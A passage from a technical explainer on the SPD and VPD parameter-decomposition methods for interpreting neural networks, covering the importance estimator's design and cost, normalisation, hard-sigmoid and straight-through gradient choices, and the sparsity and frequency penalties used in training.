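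2. Eight transformer layers process the result. Each adds the output of an attention block, then the output of a feedforward block with 8,192 hidden GELU units. The attention blocks have 16 heads of width 128, and every token can draw on every other token, before or after it.
3. Another linear map turns the final 2,048 numbers into 38,912 outputs, one per subcomponent, and an activation function limits these to the range from 0 to 1: g_t = σ(W_out z⁸_t + b_out).

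VPD's estimator receives only activations from the target model, which stay the same throughout training. SPD's scoring networks instead receive the subcomponents' inner activations, so changing a read vector during training immediately changes the input to its scoring network. Without those inner activations, VPD's estimator has to learn which subcomponent each output refers to and adjust as that subcomponent changes.

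The estimator is also limited in how independently it can set the scores. Before the final activation function, all 38,912 outputs at a token are weighted sums of the same 2,048 numbers, plus constants. This may be enough, because on average only 205 subcomponents have nonzero scores at a token. But the 2,048 numbers must hold enough information from a much longer list of activations to predict all the scores.

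### Size and cost

Multiplying out the published dimensions gives the approximate size of VPD's estimator, assuming four square matrices in each attention block and leaving out biases and normalisation parameters.

| Part of the estimator | Calculation | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Input map | 27,648 × 2,048 | 56.6 million |
| Attention blocks | 8 × 4 × 2,048 × 2,048 | 134.2 million |
| Feedforward blocks | 8 × 2 × 2,048 × 8,192 | 268.4 million |
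| Output map | 2,048 × 38,912 | 79.7 million |
| Total | | about 539 million |

VPD decomposes only the 28 million parameters outside the target model's embedding table. The estimator has about 19 times that many parameters, about eight times as many as the whole target model, and over four times as many as the subcomponents, whose read and write vectors contain about 121 million numbers in total.

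Training the estimator also takes a lot of compute. Bushnaq and colleagues trained the decomposition for 400,000 steps on batches of 64 texts of 512 tokens each, or about 13 billion tokens in all. They had trained the target model on about 52 billion. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of weights times the number of tokens. By that measure, training the estimator took about twice as much compute as training the target model, even before counting the ablated runs.

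After training, scoring a text takes only one normal run of the target model and one run of the estimator.

The estimator's size could be a serious obstacle for larger models. If the ratio of estimator weights to decomposed weights stayed the same, a model with 8 billion decomposed weights would need an estimator with about 150 billion weights. Nobody has shown that an estimator must be this large, but the VPD paper says in its training advice that larger target models will probably need larger estimators.

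### Sharing one network, and the designs in between

Even so, a shared network is economical for the amount of information it uses. The following estimates are for VPD's 38,912 subcomponents, with 16 hidden units in every separate network:

- Separate networks that receive only the inner activation would have about 1.9 million parameters in total.
- Separate networks that receive the whole input vector of their matrix would have about 1 billion.
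- Separate networks that receive all 27,648 activations would have about 17 billion.

The shared transformer also uses information from other matrices and tokens, but it has fewer parameters than the second option because it computes intermediate results once and reuses them for many scores.

The developers tried several designs between SPD's and VPD's. In the VPD paper's contribution statement, Bushnaq and colleagues credit Oliver Clive-Griffin with the final transformer and three earlier designs: a vector MLP, a shared MLP and a global shared MLP. The table compares the inputs available to each design.

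| Design | Separate network for each | Activations from other matrices | Information from later tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar MLP (SPD) | Subcomponent | No | No |
| Vector MLP | Subcomponent | No | No |
| Attention before MLPs | Subcomponent, after a shared attention layer | No | Yes |
| Shared MLP | Matrix | No | No |
| Global shared MLP | Target model | Yes | No |
| Shared transformer (VPD) | Target model | Yes | Yes |

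The global shared MLP joins the activations from all layers, passes them through one network, and divides the outputs among the matrices. *Feature/global ci fn*, a draft proposal by the GitHub account danbraunai-goodfire (2026), introduces this design to the public code. It argues that separate estimators for each layer share too few parameters and may miss patterns that span layers.

This design could handle the layer-3 neuron example, because it receives activations from later layers, but not the two texts about Anna, because the activations it receives at the first token are identical in both. The transformer adds the missing information from later tokens.

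These arguments concern only what each design can represent. The proposal lists software tests and new runs on six toy-model setups, but does not compare the estimators' accuracy. Goodfire's *SPD*, the guide to the public code, has no such comparison either. It is therefore unclear how much of VPD's success on a language model comes from the transformer rather than from its other changes to SPD.

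Estimator designs would be hard to compare fairly because the estimator and the subcomponents learn together. A weak estimator may push training toward subcomponents whose importance is easy to predict from its limited inputs. Training each type of estimator on the same frozen set of finished subcomponents might favour the design that helped produce them. Training a full decomposition with each design would avoid that bias but would take more compute.

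### Could the estimator do the explaining itself?

An estimator with 539 million weights is itself a large neural network that nobody understands, and its inputs contain nearly everything needed to compute the target model's answer. The worry is that the estimator might compute the answer itself, then select whichever subcomponents produce it.

A similar worry applies to transcoders and other methods that describe activations with sparse features. If such a method needs a very complex function to detect a feature, the target model may not represent that feature at all, and the detector may be computing it instead.

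In an appendix to the SPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues reply that this is less of a concern for their method, which should work with any way of predicting the scores. They do not give the full argument there, but the role of the scores supports their claim. A transcoder's encoder supplies the numbers that the rest of the transcoder turns into an output, whereas SPD's estimator only sets how far each subcomponent may be scaled down. The signal passing through the subcomponent still comes from the activations and the weights.

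If the scores fully satisfied the condition for mechanistic faithfulness, the output would stay about the same for every permitted setting of the masks, including all 1s. The estimator then could not pass the answer to the model through its choice of scores.

The reply is weaker when the condition holds only approximately. Suppose a decomposition has 100 made-up parts in the last layer, one for each possible next word. On every input, each part adds 10 to its word's logit, the number from which the model computes that word's probability. The estimator works out the right word from the activations, gives that part a score of 1, and gives the other 99 a score of 0. The probability of the right word then depends on the masks:

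| Masks | Probability of the right word |
|---|---|
| Equal to the scores | 99.6% |
| Random, between each score and 1 | typically about 9% |
| All equal to 1 | 1% |

If the researchers tested only the first row, the decomposition would look excellent even though the estimator had supplied the answer. Random masks expose most of the problem, but the estimator still has some influence, since 9% is better than the 1% expected from guessing. Leaving every part intact shows that the parts contain no information about which word is right.

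This kind of cheating is a practical concern. In the VPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues report that training with a loss on masks equal to the scores easily produces almost perfect reconstruction with those masks, but warn that this would not show that the decomposition had captured more of the target model's computation. They therefore use those masks only for monitoring, and train on random and adversarial ones. The estimator is less able to supply the answer through its scores when reconstruction has to hold under more of the permitted ablations.

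Even if an estimator passes every ablation test, its scores show only which subcomponents matter on an input, not why they matter there and not elsewhere. In SPD, the rule for each subcomponent is a curve that anyone can plot, but in VPD the rule is inside a large transformer, which makes it harder to inspect.

Bushnaq and colleagues partly make up for this by also reporting a simpler measure, the inner activation multiplied by the length of the write vector. It shows how strongly a subcomponent responds at its own layer, even when later layers suppress the effect. Comparing the two measures can show that a subcomponent responded strongly but did not matter, though not how the estimator produced that result.

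A simpler estimator would be easier to inspect but would not necessarily give a more faithful decomposition. As the example with B shows, an estimator with too little information can score an unneeded part as important. For this method, testing the scores with harder ablations protects against an overly powerful estimator better than simplifying it does.

### Choosing the size

For other transformers, Bushnaq and colleagues recommend the same shared design, with these rules for its size:

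- The estimator should have between half and twice as many layers as the target model.
- Its residual stream, the list of numbers passed from layer to layer, should be wider than the target model's, because it has to hold information from all of the target's activations.
- Its feedforward blocks should be about four times as wide as its residual stream.

VPD's estimator has eight layers for a four-layer target model, which puts it at the upper end of the range for depth. Its residual stream is 2,048 dimensions wide, compared with 768 in the target model.

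These rules are a starting point based on the developers' experience with this language model and several toy models. Bushnaq and colleagues say they explored the estimator's depth less than some other settings. Each layer adds about 50 million weights at this width, so a user with limited compute would have good reason to try a shallower network first. They would then need to check both the reconstruction loss and the number of subcomponents with nonzero scores, because a poor estimator could keep the loss low by marking too many subcomponents as important.

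### Better architectures and graded cut-offs

Bushnaq and colleagues consider their estimator relatively simple for a difficult task. They suspect that more sophisticated architectures would predict importance more accurately, and suggest that better estimators could help the method scale to larger models, but they do not propose a specific replacement.

One option is the earlier idea of using the inner activations of all subcomponents as inputs. These are weighted sums of activations that VPD's estimator already receives, so they would add no new information about the run. They would, however, reflect changes in the read vectors during training. The disadvantage is that VPD would need 38,912 inputs per token instead of 27,648.

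Bushnaq and colleagues also suggest the graded estimator mentioned earlier. It would predict the level of accuracy at which an explanation has to start including each subcomponent.

Suppose removing part P on some input adds 1 to the KL divergence, removing Q adds 0.05, and removing R adds 0.001. A reader who accepts an error of 0.1 needs only P in the explanation. A limit of 0.01 requires P and Q, and a limit of 0.0001 requires all three.

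Fractional scores already give some choice of detail, since one can keep only the subcomponents above a chosen score. But Bushnaq and colleagues did not train the scores for that purpose. An estimator also could not set proper cut-offs from the effect of removing each subcomponent alone. Removing one subcomponent like R is harmless at a limit of 0.01, but removing a thousand of them together could cause a much larger error.

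## Normalising the inputs and bounding the outputs

SPD and VPD differ in how they scale the activations that enter the estimator and in how they limit its raw outputs to the range from 0 to 1. These smaller design choices also affect the scores.

### RMS normalisation

The root mean square (RMS) of an activation vector a measures the typical size of its d entries:

RMS(a) = √[(1/d) Σ_i a_i²].

RMS normalisation divides every entry by this number, so the result always has an RMS of 1:

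RMSNorm(a) = a / RMS(a).

Programs usually add a tiny constant under the root to avoid dividing by zero, and many also multiply each entry by a learned factor.

Suppose one matrix receives (0.07, −0.01), which has an RMS of 0.05, and another receives (10, 70), which has an RMS of 50. An estimator that serves both matrices could combine the vectors in three ways:

| Method | Joined list |
|---|---|
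| Join without normalising | (0.07, −0.01, 10, 70) |
| Join, then normalise the whole list | (0.002, −0.0003, 0.28, 1.98) |
| Normalise each vector, then join | (1.4, −0.2, 0.2, 1.4) |

With the first two methods, the second vector stays 1,000 times larger than the first. The estimator first takes weighted sums of the list, so the small vector needs weights 1,000 times larger to have the same influence. Training could produce such weights, but only slowly, because VPD's optimiser, AdamW, changes every weight by a roughly similar amount at each step, whatever the size of its gradient. One step would therefore change the small vector's contribution about 1,000 times less than the large vector's.

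In VPD, Bushnaq and colleagues use the third method, which gives all the entries the same typical size. The vectors still differ in length, because a vector with d entries and an RMS of 1 has length √d. This length is about 28 for a matrix with 768 inputs and 55 for an MLP output matrix, which has 3,072 inputs.

The shared transformer then normalises again in each of its eight layers. If z is the list of 2,048 numbers for one token, a layer computes

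y = z + Attn(RMSNorm(z)),

z′ = y + FFN(RMSNorm(y)),

where Attn is the attention block and FFN the feedforward block. Each block receives a normalised copy, but its output is added to the original list. This keeps the input to every block at a standard size, however much the earlier blocks have added. The published formulas have no such step before the final output map, so the size of the last list can still affect the raw scores.

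### What normalisation discards

Normalising each activation vector removes its size, so the estimator receives only its direction.

Size can matter. Take the small matrix from the earlier examples, whose first output, minus 12, goes to a ReLU neuron:

| Input | Normalised input | Neuron's output with part B | Neuron's output without part B |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | (1.34, 0.45) | 0 | 0 |
| (6, 2) | (1.34, 0.45) | 8 | 4 |

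Part B is needed on the second input but not the first. An estimator that received only this matrix's normalised input would have to give B the same score on both.

VPD's estimator can often recover the missing information from the inputs to later matrices, because a nonlinearity can turn a difference in size into a difference in direction. Suppose a second ReLU neuron receives the matrix's second output, with no constant added. The two neurons then output (0, 4) on the first input and (8, 8) on the second. After normalisation these become (0, 1.41) and (1, 1), which are easy to tell apart.

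The target model also uses RMS normalisation. If it normalises before each block, as most current transformers do, the inputs to its query, key, value and MLP input matrices already have a roughly standard size, so the estimator's own normalisation removes little from them.

Normalisation discards more information for the attention output and MLP output matrices, whose inputs come from inside a block. For example, an attention head may average several value vectors that nearly cancel. If the other heads' outputs are also small, the attention output matrix receives a very short vector, and its subcomponents add almost nothing to the model's calculation. After normalisation, that vector is as long as any other, so the estimator must predict the subcomponents' low importance from its other inputs.

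The VPD paper describes this normalisation but reports no experiment comparing it with raw activations, so its effect on the scores is unknown. An alternative would be to supply the RMS of each vector as an additional input, which would add only 24 numbers per token to the existing 27,648.

SPD's small scoring networks receive the raw inner activation, which keeps its size. In the table above, part B has an inner activation of 2 on (3, 1) and 4 on (6, 2), so its network could learn a low score for the first and a high score for the second. SPD also has less need to normalise because each network has only one input, so there is no larger vector to outweigh it.

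### The scale of U and V

The scale of the inner activation is arbitrary, because it depends on how scale is split between a subcomponent's read vector V and write vector U. Doubling V and halving U doubles the inner activation but leaves the rank-one matrix unchanged.

Part A of the small matrix has read vector (1, 1) and write vector (2, 1). Read vector (10, 10) and write vector (0.2, 0.1) produce the same part. On the input (3, 1), the inner activation is 4 for the first pair and 40 for the second, although A outputs (8, 4) either way. Comparing raw inner activations across subcomponents could therefore make a weak subcomponent look stronger than a strong one.

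This is why the activations that Bushnaq and colleagues report alongside VPD's scores include the length of the write vector:

activation of c = ‖U_c‖ (V_c·a).

For part A, this gives √5 × 4 ≈ 8.9 with the first pair of vectors and 0.224 × 40 ≈ 8.9 with the second. The absolute value of the corrected activation is the length of the subcomponent's output vector, which is (8, 4) here. The sign is still arbitrary, because negating both U and V flips it without changing the matrix, so comparisons of strength between subcomponents should use the absolute value.

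VPD's estimator does not use inner activations, so the scale of V cannot affect its scores. In SPD, rescaling V can change a subcomponent's score until its scoring network adjusts, even when the subcomponent has not changed.

The scale also matters when researchers use a learned subcomponent to edit the original weights. Christensen and Smith first scale both vectors to length 1, giving û and v̂, and then compute

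W − (ûᵀWv̂) û v̂ᵀ.

The number in brackets measures how much of this pair of directions is in W, so the arbitrary lengths of U and V don't affect the edit. For the small matrix and part A, the formula removes exactly A.

The formula can remove more than the subcomponent when others overlap with it. If we replace B with a part whose read and write vectors are both (1, 0), W has rows (3, 2) and (1, 1), and the formula subtracts 1.2 times A. Setting A's mask to 0 would subtract A once. The two kinds of removal can therefore affect the model's output differently, so testing one does not necessarily test the other.

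### Reaching exactly 0 and 1

The estimator's raw output z can be any number, so a final function must limit it to between 0 and 1. A common choice is the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which approaches 0 and 1 but never reaches them. At z = −5, for example, it gives 0.0067. With a sigmoid, all 38,912 of VPD's subcomponents would have nonzero scores on every token. L0, the average number of nonzero scores per token, would then always be 38,912 and could not measure sparsity.

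In the SPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues use a hard sigmoid instead:

- σ_H(z) = 0 if z is below 0;
- σ_H(z) = z if z is between 0 and 1;
- σ_H(z) = 1 if z is above 1.

Its scores can be exactly 0 or exactly 1. VPD uses the same basic function.

Some software libraries use the name "hard sigmoid" for a different function. *HSigmoid* in the computer-vision library MMCV computes (z + 3)/6 by default, then limits the result to between 0 and 1. For a raw output of −0.5 it gives 0.42, whereas the hard sigmoid in SPD gives 0. Anyone reimplementing these estimators with a ready-made function should check which version it is.

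Training may not produce exact zeros even when they are possible. According to Goodfire's *SPD paper report*, a page of results from the SPD training runs, many scores in the three-layer toy model were slightly above 0, although those subcomponents had little influence on the ablated runs. Counting every nonzero score there would overstate how many subcomponents matter. Later versions of the code use a higher threshold, such as 0.1, when plotting these counts.

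### Flat regions and leaks

The hard sigmoid makes training harder because it is flat below 0 and above 1. Training adjusts the estimator according to how the loss L changes with each raw output:

dL/dz = (dL/dg) × (dg/dz).

In a flat region, dg/dz is 0. Suppose the estimator outputs z = −0.5 for a subcomponent that the model needs. The score is 0, so the ablated model gives the wrong output. A higher score would reduce the loss, but a slight increase in z would leave the score at 0, so the gradient is 0 and training doesn't correct the estimator.

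In SPD, a subcomponent's scoring network stops learning if its raw output is below 0 on every training input, because it then gets no gradient. It can recover only if changes to the read vector happen to push the raw output above 0. In VPD's shared transformer, gradients from other subcomponents continue to change the shared layers, but the output weights that serve only the inactive subcomponent get no gradient.

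SPD avoids this with two leaky versions of the function, each with a small slope of 0.01 on one side. The lower-leaky version is

- 0.01z if z is below 0;
- z if z is between 0 and 1;
- 1 if z is above 1.

The upper-leaky version is

- 0 if z is below 0;
- z if z is between 0 and 1;
- 1 + 0.01(z − 1) if z is above 1.

SPD uses the lower-leaky version to build the masks for its reconstruction losses, because its nonzero gradient for inputs below 0 allows these losses to raise scores that are too low. It uses the upper-leaky version in the minimality penalty, because a nonzero gradient for inputs above 1 allows the penalty to lower scores that are too high.

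VPD keeps the upper-leaky version for its sparsity penalties but changes the lower-leaky one. Raw outputs of −0.5 and 1.4 give these results:

| Function | Result for −0.5 | Result for 1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain hard sigmoid | 0 | 1 |
| Lower-leaky, SPD | −0.005 | 1 |
| Lower-leaky, VPD | 0 | 1 |
| Upper-leaky, both methods | 0 | 1.004 |

The 1.004 appears only in the penalty, so it never makes a mask larger than 1. SPD's −0.005, however, goes into the formula for the mask:

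m = −0.005 + 1.005r.

The mask is negative whenever the source r is below about 0.005, which happens in about 0.5% of random draws. A negative mask reverses a subcomponent's contribution instead of merely reducing it.

Bushnaq and colleagues deliberately allowed masks slightly below zero. They reasoned that if a subcomponent has no influence on the output, scaling it by a small negative number should usually do no harm either. They did not allow masks larger than 1, because a subcomponent that does influence the output cannot safely be scaled up. They also kept negative scores out of the minimality penalty, because including them would have removed the incentive to make the scores sparse.

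The argument is reasonable for a subcomponent with no influence, but many unneeded subcomponents still have a small effect. The function also doesn't limit how negative a score can be. A raw output of −50 gives a score of −0.5, so the mask can be anywhere from −0.5 to 1 and is negative in a third of random draws. A subcomponent that normally adds 10 to a total could then subtract as much as 5.

### VPD's straight-through estimator

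In the VPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues report that negative masks made training unstable. Their new function gives a score of exactly 0 for every negative raw output but still passes back some gradient, using a straight-through estimator. This standard technique computes a function's output normally but replaces its slope when computing gradients. It is unrelated to the importance estimator, despite the similar name.

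For a raw output below 0, VPD uses

- dL/dz = 0.01 × dL/dg if dL/dg is negative;
- dL/dz = 0 if dL/dg is positive.

Gradient descent moves a number in the opposite direction to its gradient. A negative dL/dg means that a higher score would reduce the loss, and a positive one means that a lower score would. At a raw output of −0.5, the rule works as follows:

| dL/dg | Gradient passed back | Effect on the raw output |
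|---|---|---|
| −2 | −0.02 | Moves up towards 0 |
| +2 | 0 | No push |

If the function also passed back positive gradients, the second case would push the raw output further down. The score would stay at 0, so the loss would not improve, and the next step could push the raw output down again. It might drift from −0.5 to −50 without changing the masks. If the subcomponent later became necessary, training would have to bring the raw output all the way back before the score could rise.

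The developers added this sign rule as a second correction after Bushnaq noticed a problem with the previous version. The VPD paper's contribution statement credits Linda Linsefors with the idea.

The rule passes back a gradient that points in a useful direction but is not the true gradient, since a small increase from −0.5 still leaves the score at 0. This gradient is only 1% of its usual size, but that may not slow recovery much. AdamW adjusts each weight's steps to the typical size of that weight's gradients, so the output weights of a subcomponent that is inactive on every input could still move at close to normal speed.

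### The matrix that split into too many parts

Negative masks also appear to explain a puzzling result that the SPD paper reports for the output matrix of the toy network that computes 100 functions with 50 neurons. This matrix carries the neurons' results to the rest of the network.

Bushnaq and colleagues were at first unsure how this matrix should decompose. It could contain a separate mechanism for each of the 100 functions, as the earlier APD results suggested. Or it could be a single mechanism that passes on the results of all 50 neurons together. In that case, because the matrix has rank 50, SPD should find 50 rank-one parts, all of them important on nearly every input.

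They trained decompositions with minimality penalties of different strengths. Then they gave the network one feature at a time, with a value of 0.75, and plotted the importance scores:

- When the penalty was too weak, several subcomponents of the input matrix were important for the same feature.
- At a suitable strength, each subcomponent of the input matrix was important for one feature, and the output matrix had 50 subcomponents that were important together.
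- When the penalty was too strong, the output matrix split into about 100 subcomponents, roughly one per feature. Many also had small scores for other features. The main scores fell far below 1, and the reconstruction losses were high.

Bushnaq and colleagues concluded that 50 was the right number and that APD had found 100 because of a poor choice of k, the preset number of active parts. But the split under a strong penalty was awkward for their own method because it resembled feature splitting. This is a known problem with sparse descriptions of activations, in which allowing more features divides the same computation into ever finer pieces. Parameter decomposition should resist it because the parts have to sum to the original weights.

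In the VPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues report that the excess splitting largely disappears when they use the straight-through estimator. In their post announcing VPD, they attribute the splitting to a "math bug" in the lower-leaky sigmoid. They add that it differed from ordinary feature splitting because it appeared when they strengthened the penalty, not when they allowed more subcomponents.

They do not explain how negative masks produced the split, but the minimality penalty may have contributed. It treats every negative raw output as a score of 0, so the estimator could make a score negative without penalty. With random sources, a score of g gives an average mask of (1 + g)/2, which is 0.5 when g is 0 and 0.25 when g is −0.5. The estimator could therefore have used negative scores to adjust the average contribution of supposedly unimportant subcomponents on each input.

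Those adjustments could have lowered the penalty on the split. If a rank-50 matrix has 100 parts, their read vectors overlap, so parts that belong to absent features still respond to the feature that is present. The estimator might have used negative scores to reduce this interference without incurring the penalty for higher scores elsewhere, but VPD's function rules out negative scores.

The published plots could not have shown the negative scores because they show the upper-leaky values, as Goodfire explains, and these are 0 for every negative raw output. A subcomponent could therefore have a score of 0 in the plot while the reconstruction losses used a negative score.

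The correction removes an apparent counterexample, but the evidence for it comes from only one toy network. Bushnaq and colleagues describe the improved result in one sentence, without a plot, and their word "largely" implies that some splitting remained. The SPD paper's main result for this network is less affected, because the method had already found 50 parts at a suitable penalty despite the fault.

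Christensen and Smith's work on transformers came out before the correction. They say they use the leaky hard sigmoid and mention no change to it, so negative masks may have influenced their decompositions too. Repeating their runs with VPD's version would show whether the number of subcomponents they found depends on this detail.

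## Training with random ablations and sparsity penalties

SPD and VPD train the subcomponents and the estimator together. Errors in the ablated output push scores up, and penalties on the scores push them down.

### One training step

A step of VPD goes as follows:

1. Run the target model on a batch of 64 texts of 512 tokens each. Record its outputs and the activations that enter each decomposed matrix.
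2. Run the estimator on those activations. It gives 38,912 scores at each of 32,768 tokens, or about 1.3 billion scores.
3. Draw a random source r between 0 and 1 for every score, and one for each matrix's delta component at each token.
4. Turn each score and its source into a mask, m = g + (1 − g)r.
5. Run the model on the same texts again, with the masks applied to the weights.
6. Measure the difference between the two sets of outputs, and compute the penalties on the scores and on the delta components.
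7. Add up the losses, compute the gradient of the total, and update the read vectors, the write vectors and the estimator's weights together.

VPD also runs the model with masks that an adversary chooses, which the next section covers. SPD's training step is broadly the same but has no delta component or adversary.

Each token has its own masks, so each token in effect passes through different weight matrices. The program can avoid building these matrices by multiplying each subcomponent's inner activation by its mask, scaling the subcomponent's write vector by the result, and adding up the scaled vectors. For parts A and B of the small matrix from the background section, the input (3, 1) gives inner activations of 4 and 2. With masks of 1 and 0.4, the output is 1 × 4 × (2, 1) + 0.4 × 2 × (1, 0) = (8.8, 4).

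The scores come from the normal run, but the ablated run uses its own activations. Ablations in early layers therefore change the inputs to later layers, and the loss includes the effects of those changes.

The stochastic reconstruction loss is the average difference between the two runs over the B texts in the batch:

L_stoch = (1/B) Σ_b D(f(x_b | W), f(x_b | W′(x_b, r))),

where D is the KL divergence or, for the toy models, the mean squared error.

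### Gradients through a random mask

To train the estimator, the program must calculate how the loss would change if a score changed slightly. It could not do so if it simply drew each mask from the range between g and 1, because the draw would return a number with no formula linking it to g. In the SPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues use a standard technique called the reparametrisation trick, which puts all the randomness into r. For a given r, the mask is an ordinary function of the score, and

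dm/dg = 1 − r.

Suppose the correct output is 10 and comes entirely from one subcomponent, which has a score of 0.6. With the squared error as the loss, two possible draws give these results:

| Source r | Mask | Output | Loss | Gradient dL/dg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.70 | 7.0 | 9.00 | −45 |
| 0.90 | 0.96 | 9.6 | 0.16 | −0.8 |

Both gradients are negative, so gradient descent raises the score. The deeper ablation gives a gradient of much larger magnitude, because it causes a larger error and because the mask depends more on the score when r is small.

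The same run also trains the read and write vectors, whose gradients are proportional to the mask. Christensen and Smith give this as one reason for random sampling, since it lets training improve even subcomponents with a score of 0.

### Why one sample is enough

The program could draw several complete sets of sources for each batch, run the model once with each set, and average the losses. In SPD's formula, S is the number of sets, and Bushnaq and colleagues found S = 1 sufficient. In the VPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues report that training behaves similarly with more sets.

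A single sample gives the correct gradient on average, even if it is noisy on any one step. Four samples would halve the noise from the sources but require four ablated runs. Using that compute for four steps with new texts gives as many draws and more varied data. One sample is also large, with over a billion separate sources in VPD, and training repeats the draw 400,000 times.

### Why reconstruction alone would drive scores to 1

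In the example above, the output falls short by 10(1 − g)(1 − r). Squaring this and averaging over all values of r gives an expected loss of

100(1 − g)²/3.

The expected loss is 33.3 at a score of 0, 5.3 at 0.6 and 0 at 1. Minimizing this loss therefore raises the score to 1, which is correct because producing the output requires the whole subcomponent.

Lowering a score never reduces the reconstruction loss. If a subcomponent has no effect on the output, the loss is the same at every score, so an unnecessary score of 1 does not change. If it has a tiny effect, the loss is still lowest at a score of 1.

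### The minimality penalty

SPD and VPD therefore charge for every score above 0. The penalty for one token is

Σ_c |g_c|^p,

summed over the subcomponents of all the matrices. VPD averages this over the tokens in the batch. The exponent p is a positive number that the researchers choose, and a coefficient sets the weight of the penalty relative to the reconstruction losses.

In the running example, a coefficient of 10 with p = 1 adds 10g to the loss. The total is then lowest at g = 0.85 instead of 1, so even a fully necessary subcomponent gets a score that is slightly too low. Bushnaq and colleagues argue in the SPD paper that this does little harm, because the score sets only the lowest permitted mask. A score of 0.95 allows masking to remove up to 5% of a subcomponent but doesn't shrink the subcomponent itself.

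They also describe an ideal case in which idle mechanisms have no influence on the output and training has no batch noise or rounding error. In that case, any coefficient above zero would make the desired decomposition the best solution. Real networks meet none of these conditions, so the coefficient also determines how small an effect must be for training to ignore it.

### Choosing and annealing p

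The exponent determines which scores the penalty pushes hardest. The table compares a low score with a high one.

| | p = 2 | p = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a score of 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.40 |
| Cost of a score of 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| Saving from lowering 0.1 to 0 | 0.01 | 0.40 |
| Saving from lowering 0.9 to 0.8 | 0.17 | 0.04 |

At p = 2, the penalty pushes high scores down strongly but low scores only weakly, so many unneeded subcomponents would keep small positive scores. At p = 0.4, the penalty on a score of 0.1 is over 40% of the penalty on a score of 0.9. Reducing a small score to zero therefore lowers the penalty substantially, while high scores face little pressure to shrink. As p approaches 0, the penalty on every nonzero score approaches 1, and the total approaches L0, the number of subcomponents in use.

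A small p is therefore closer to what the researchers want to minimise, but training with it from the start is difficult. At p = 0.4, the penalty's slope is 0.4 at a score of 1, 1.6 at a score of 0.1, and about 25 at a score of 0.001. A useful subcomponent with a low score early in training would need a very strong signal from the reconstruction loss to raise that score. At p = 2, the penalty is almost flat near 0, so the score can rise easily.

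VPD starts with the easy problem and moves gradually to the accurate one. The exponent falls in a straight line over the whole run:

p(t) = 2.0 − 1.6 t/t_max.

In a 400,000-step run, p is 1.2 halfway through and drops below 1 after step 250,000. The penalty pushes harder on low scores than on high ones only after that point. Christensen and Smith also lowered p during training, but from 0.9 to 0.1, so their penalty pushed harder on low scores from the beginning.

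An exponent above 1 can work for the penalty on importance scores, even though it rewards pointless splitting in methods that describe activations with sparse features. In those methods, replacing one feature of strength 1 with two identical features of strength 0.5 lowers the sum of squares from 1 to 0.5 without changing the output. Bushnaq and colleagues point out in the SPD paper that importance scores don't have this weakness. If training split a necessary subcomponent into two halves, the model would need both halves in full, so each would have a score of about 1 and the penalty would rise from 1 to 2.

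### Two computations in one subcomponent

The minimality penalty cannot detect a subcomponent that does two unrelated jobs. Suppose one part of a matrix reads the first entry of its input, writes to the direction (1, 0), and matters only in computer code. Another part reads the second entry, writes to the same direction, and matters only in recipes. Because both write to the same direction, their sum is also a rank-one matrix, with read vector (1, 1) and write vector (1, 0). Training could find the two separate parts or the combined one.

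If two subcomponents each matter on 500 different tokens, a single subcomponent combining them matters on 1,000, and the minimality penalty is the same either way. In the VPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues report signs of this fault in certain decompositions. Some subcomponents seemed to take part in two unrelated computations, one when the inner activation was strongly positive and another when it was strongly negative.

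They also give a theoretical example with 64 small circuits packed into layers only 21 neurons wide. The circuits form groups of eight that share the same starting or ending neurons, and only one circuit is active at a time. The sum of the eight circuits in a group is again a rank-one matrix, so the minimality penalty does not push training to separate eight combined subcomponents into the 64 real circuits.

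VPD therefore adds a frequency penalty. For each subcomponent, let s_c be the sum of |g|^p over all the tokens in the batch. When scores are 0 or 1, this is simply the number of tokens on which the subcomponent matters. The penalty is

(1/BT) Σ_c s_c log₂(1 + s_c),

where BT is the number of tokens in the batch. The logarithm makes each use of a subcomponent slightly more expensive the more often training has it in use. The following figures leave out the division by BT:

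| | One part, used on 1,000 tokens | Two parts, used on 500 tokens each |
|---|---|---|
| Minimality penalty | 1,000 | 2 × 500 = 1,000 |
| Frequency penalty | 1,000 × log₂ 1,001 ≈ 9,967 | 2 × 500 × log₂ 501 ≈ 8,969 |
| Total, with the frequency penalty at half weight | 5,984 | 5,484 |

Separating the two jobs now lowers the penalty by about 8%. This reduction disappears if the jobs often occur together, because the model then needs both parts on the shared tokens. With the weights in the table, the two options have the same penalty when about 80 of the 1,000 tokens need both parts. Splitting a single computation into two parts that the model always uses together would double the penalty.

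This gentle pressure limits what the penalty can do. A reader of Bushnaq and colleagues' post announcing VPD objected that the circuits most worth understanding, such as any behind deceptive behaviour, may be active on many tokens. One of the developers replied that VPD can find such mechanisms. It captured a general tendency to attend to the previous token with one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent, both of which the model uses on nearly every token. But the developer conceded that VPD would struggle to separate many circuits in the same layer if the model used all of them on every token. In that case, the frequency penalty gives no incentive to separate them.

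### The description-length argument

The form s log₂(1 + s) came mostly from trial and error, according to the VPD paper. Bushnaq and colleagues also offer a justification based on how many bits it takes to describe the subcomponents accurately enough.

Suppose someone stores a subcomponent's numbers with b bits of precision. Each extra bit halves the rounding error, so the error δ is proportional to 2^(−b). Assume that this error has no effect on tokens where the subcomponent is unimportant, and that it raises the KL divergence by about aδⁿ on each token where it is important, for some constants a and n. Over a batch with s important tokens, the total damage is then about s·aδⁿ. Keeping this below a fixed limit requires

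b > (1/n) log₂ s + a constant.

A subcomponent that the model uses more often must be stored more precisely, because the same rounding error does damage in more places. With n = 2, for example, a subcomponent used four times as often needs one more bit per number.

Describing what the network does on each token requires listing the subcomponents it uses there. If every use takes b bits per number, the total number of bits over the batch grows with s × b, which contains a term proportional to s log₂ s. The remaining terms are proportional to s and are already covered by the minimality penalty.

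The argument depends on counting a subcomponent's bits each time the model uses it. If they were counted only once, two separate subcomponents would take more bits than one combined subcomponent, so the argument would favor combining them. It also assumes that a rounding error does the same damage on every token and for every subcomponent. The argument makes the logarithm a reasonable choice but doesn't establish that it is the right one, and Bushnaq and colleagues say they are not confident that it is optimal.

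Because s is a total over the batch, doubling the batch size roughly doubles s and adds about 1 to the logarithm in the formula. For a part used on 1,000 tokens per batch, this raises the combined penalty per use by about 8% at VPD's settings. A larger batch may therefore need a slightly lower minimality coefficient to keep the same sparsity.

### Which matrices to mask

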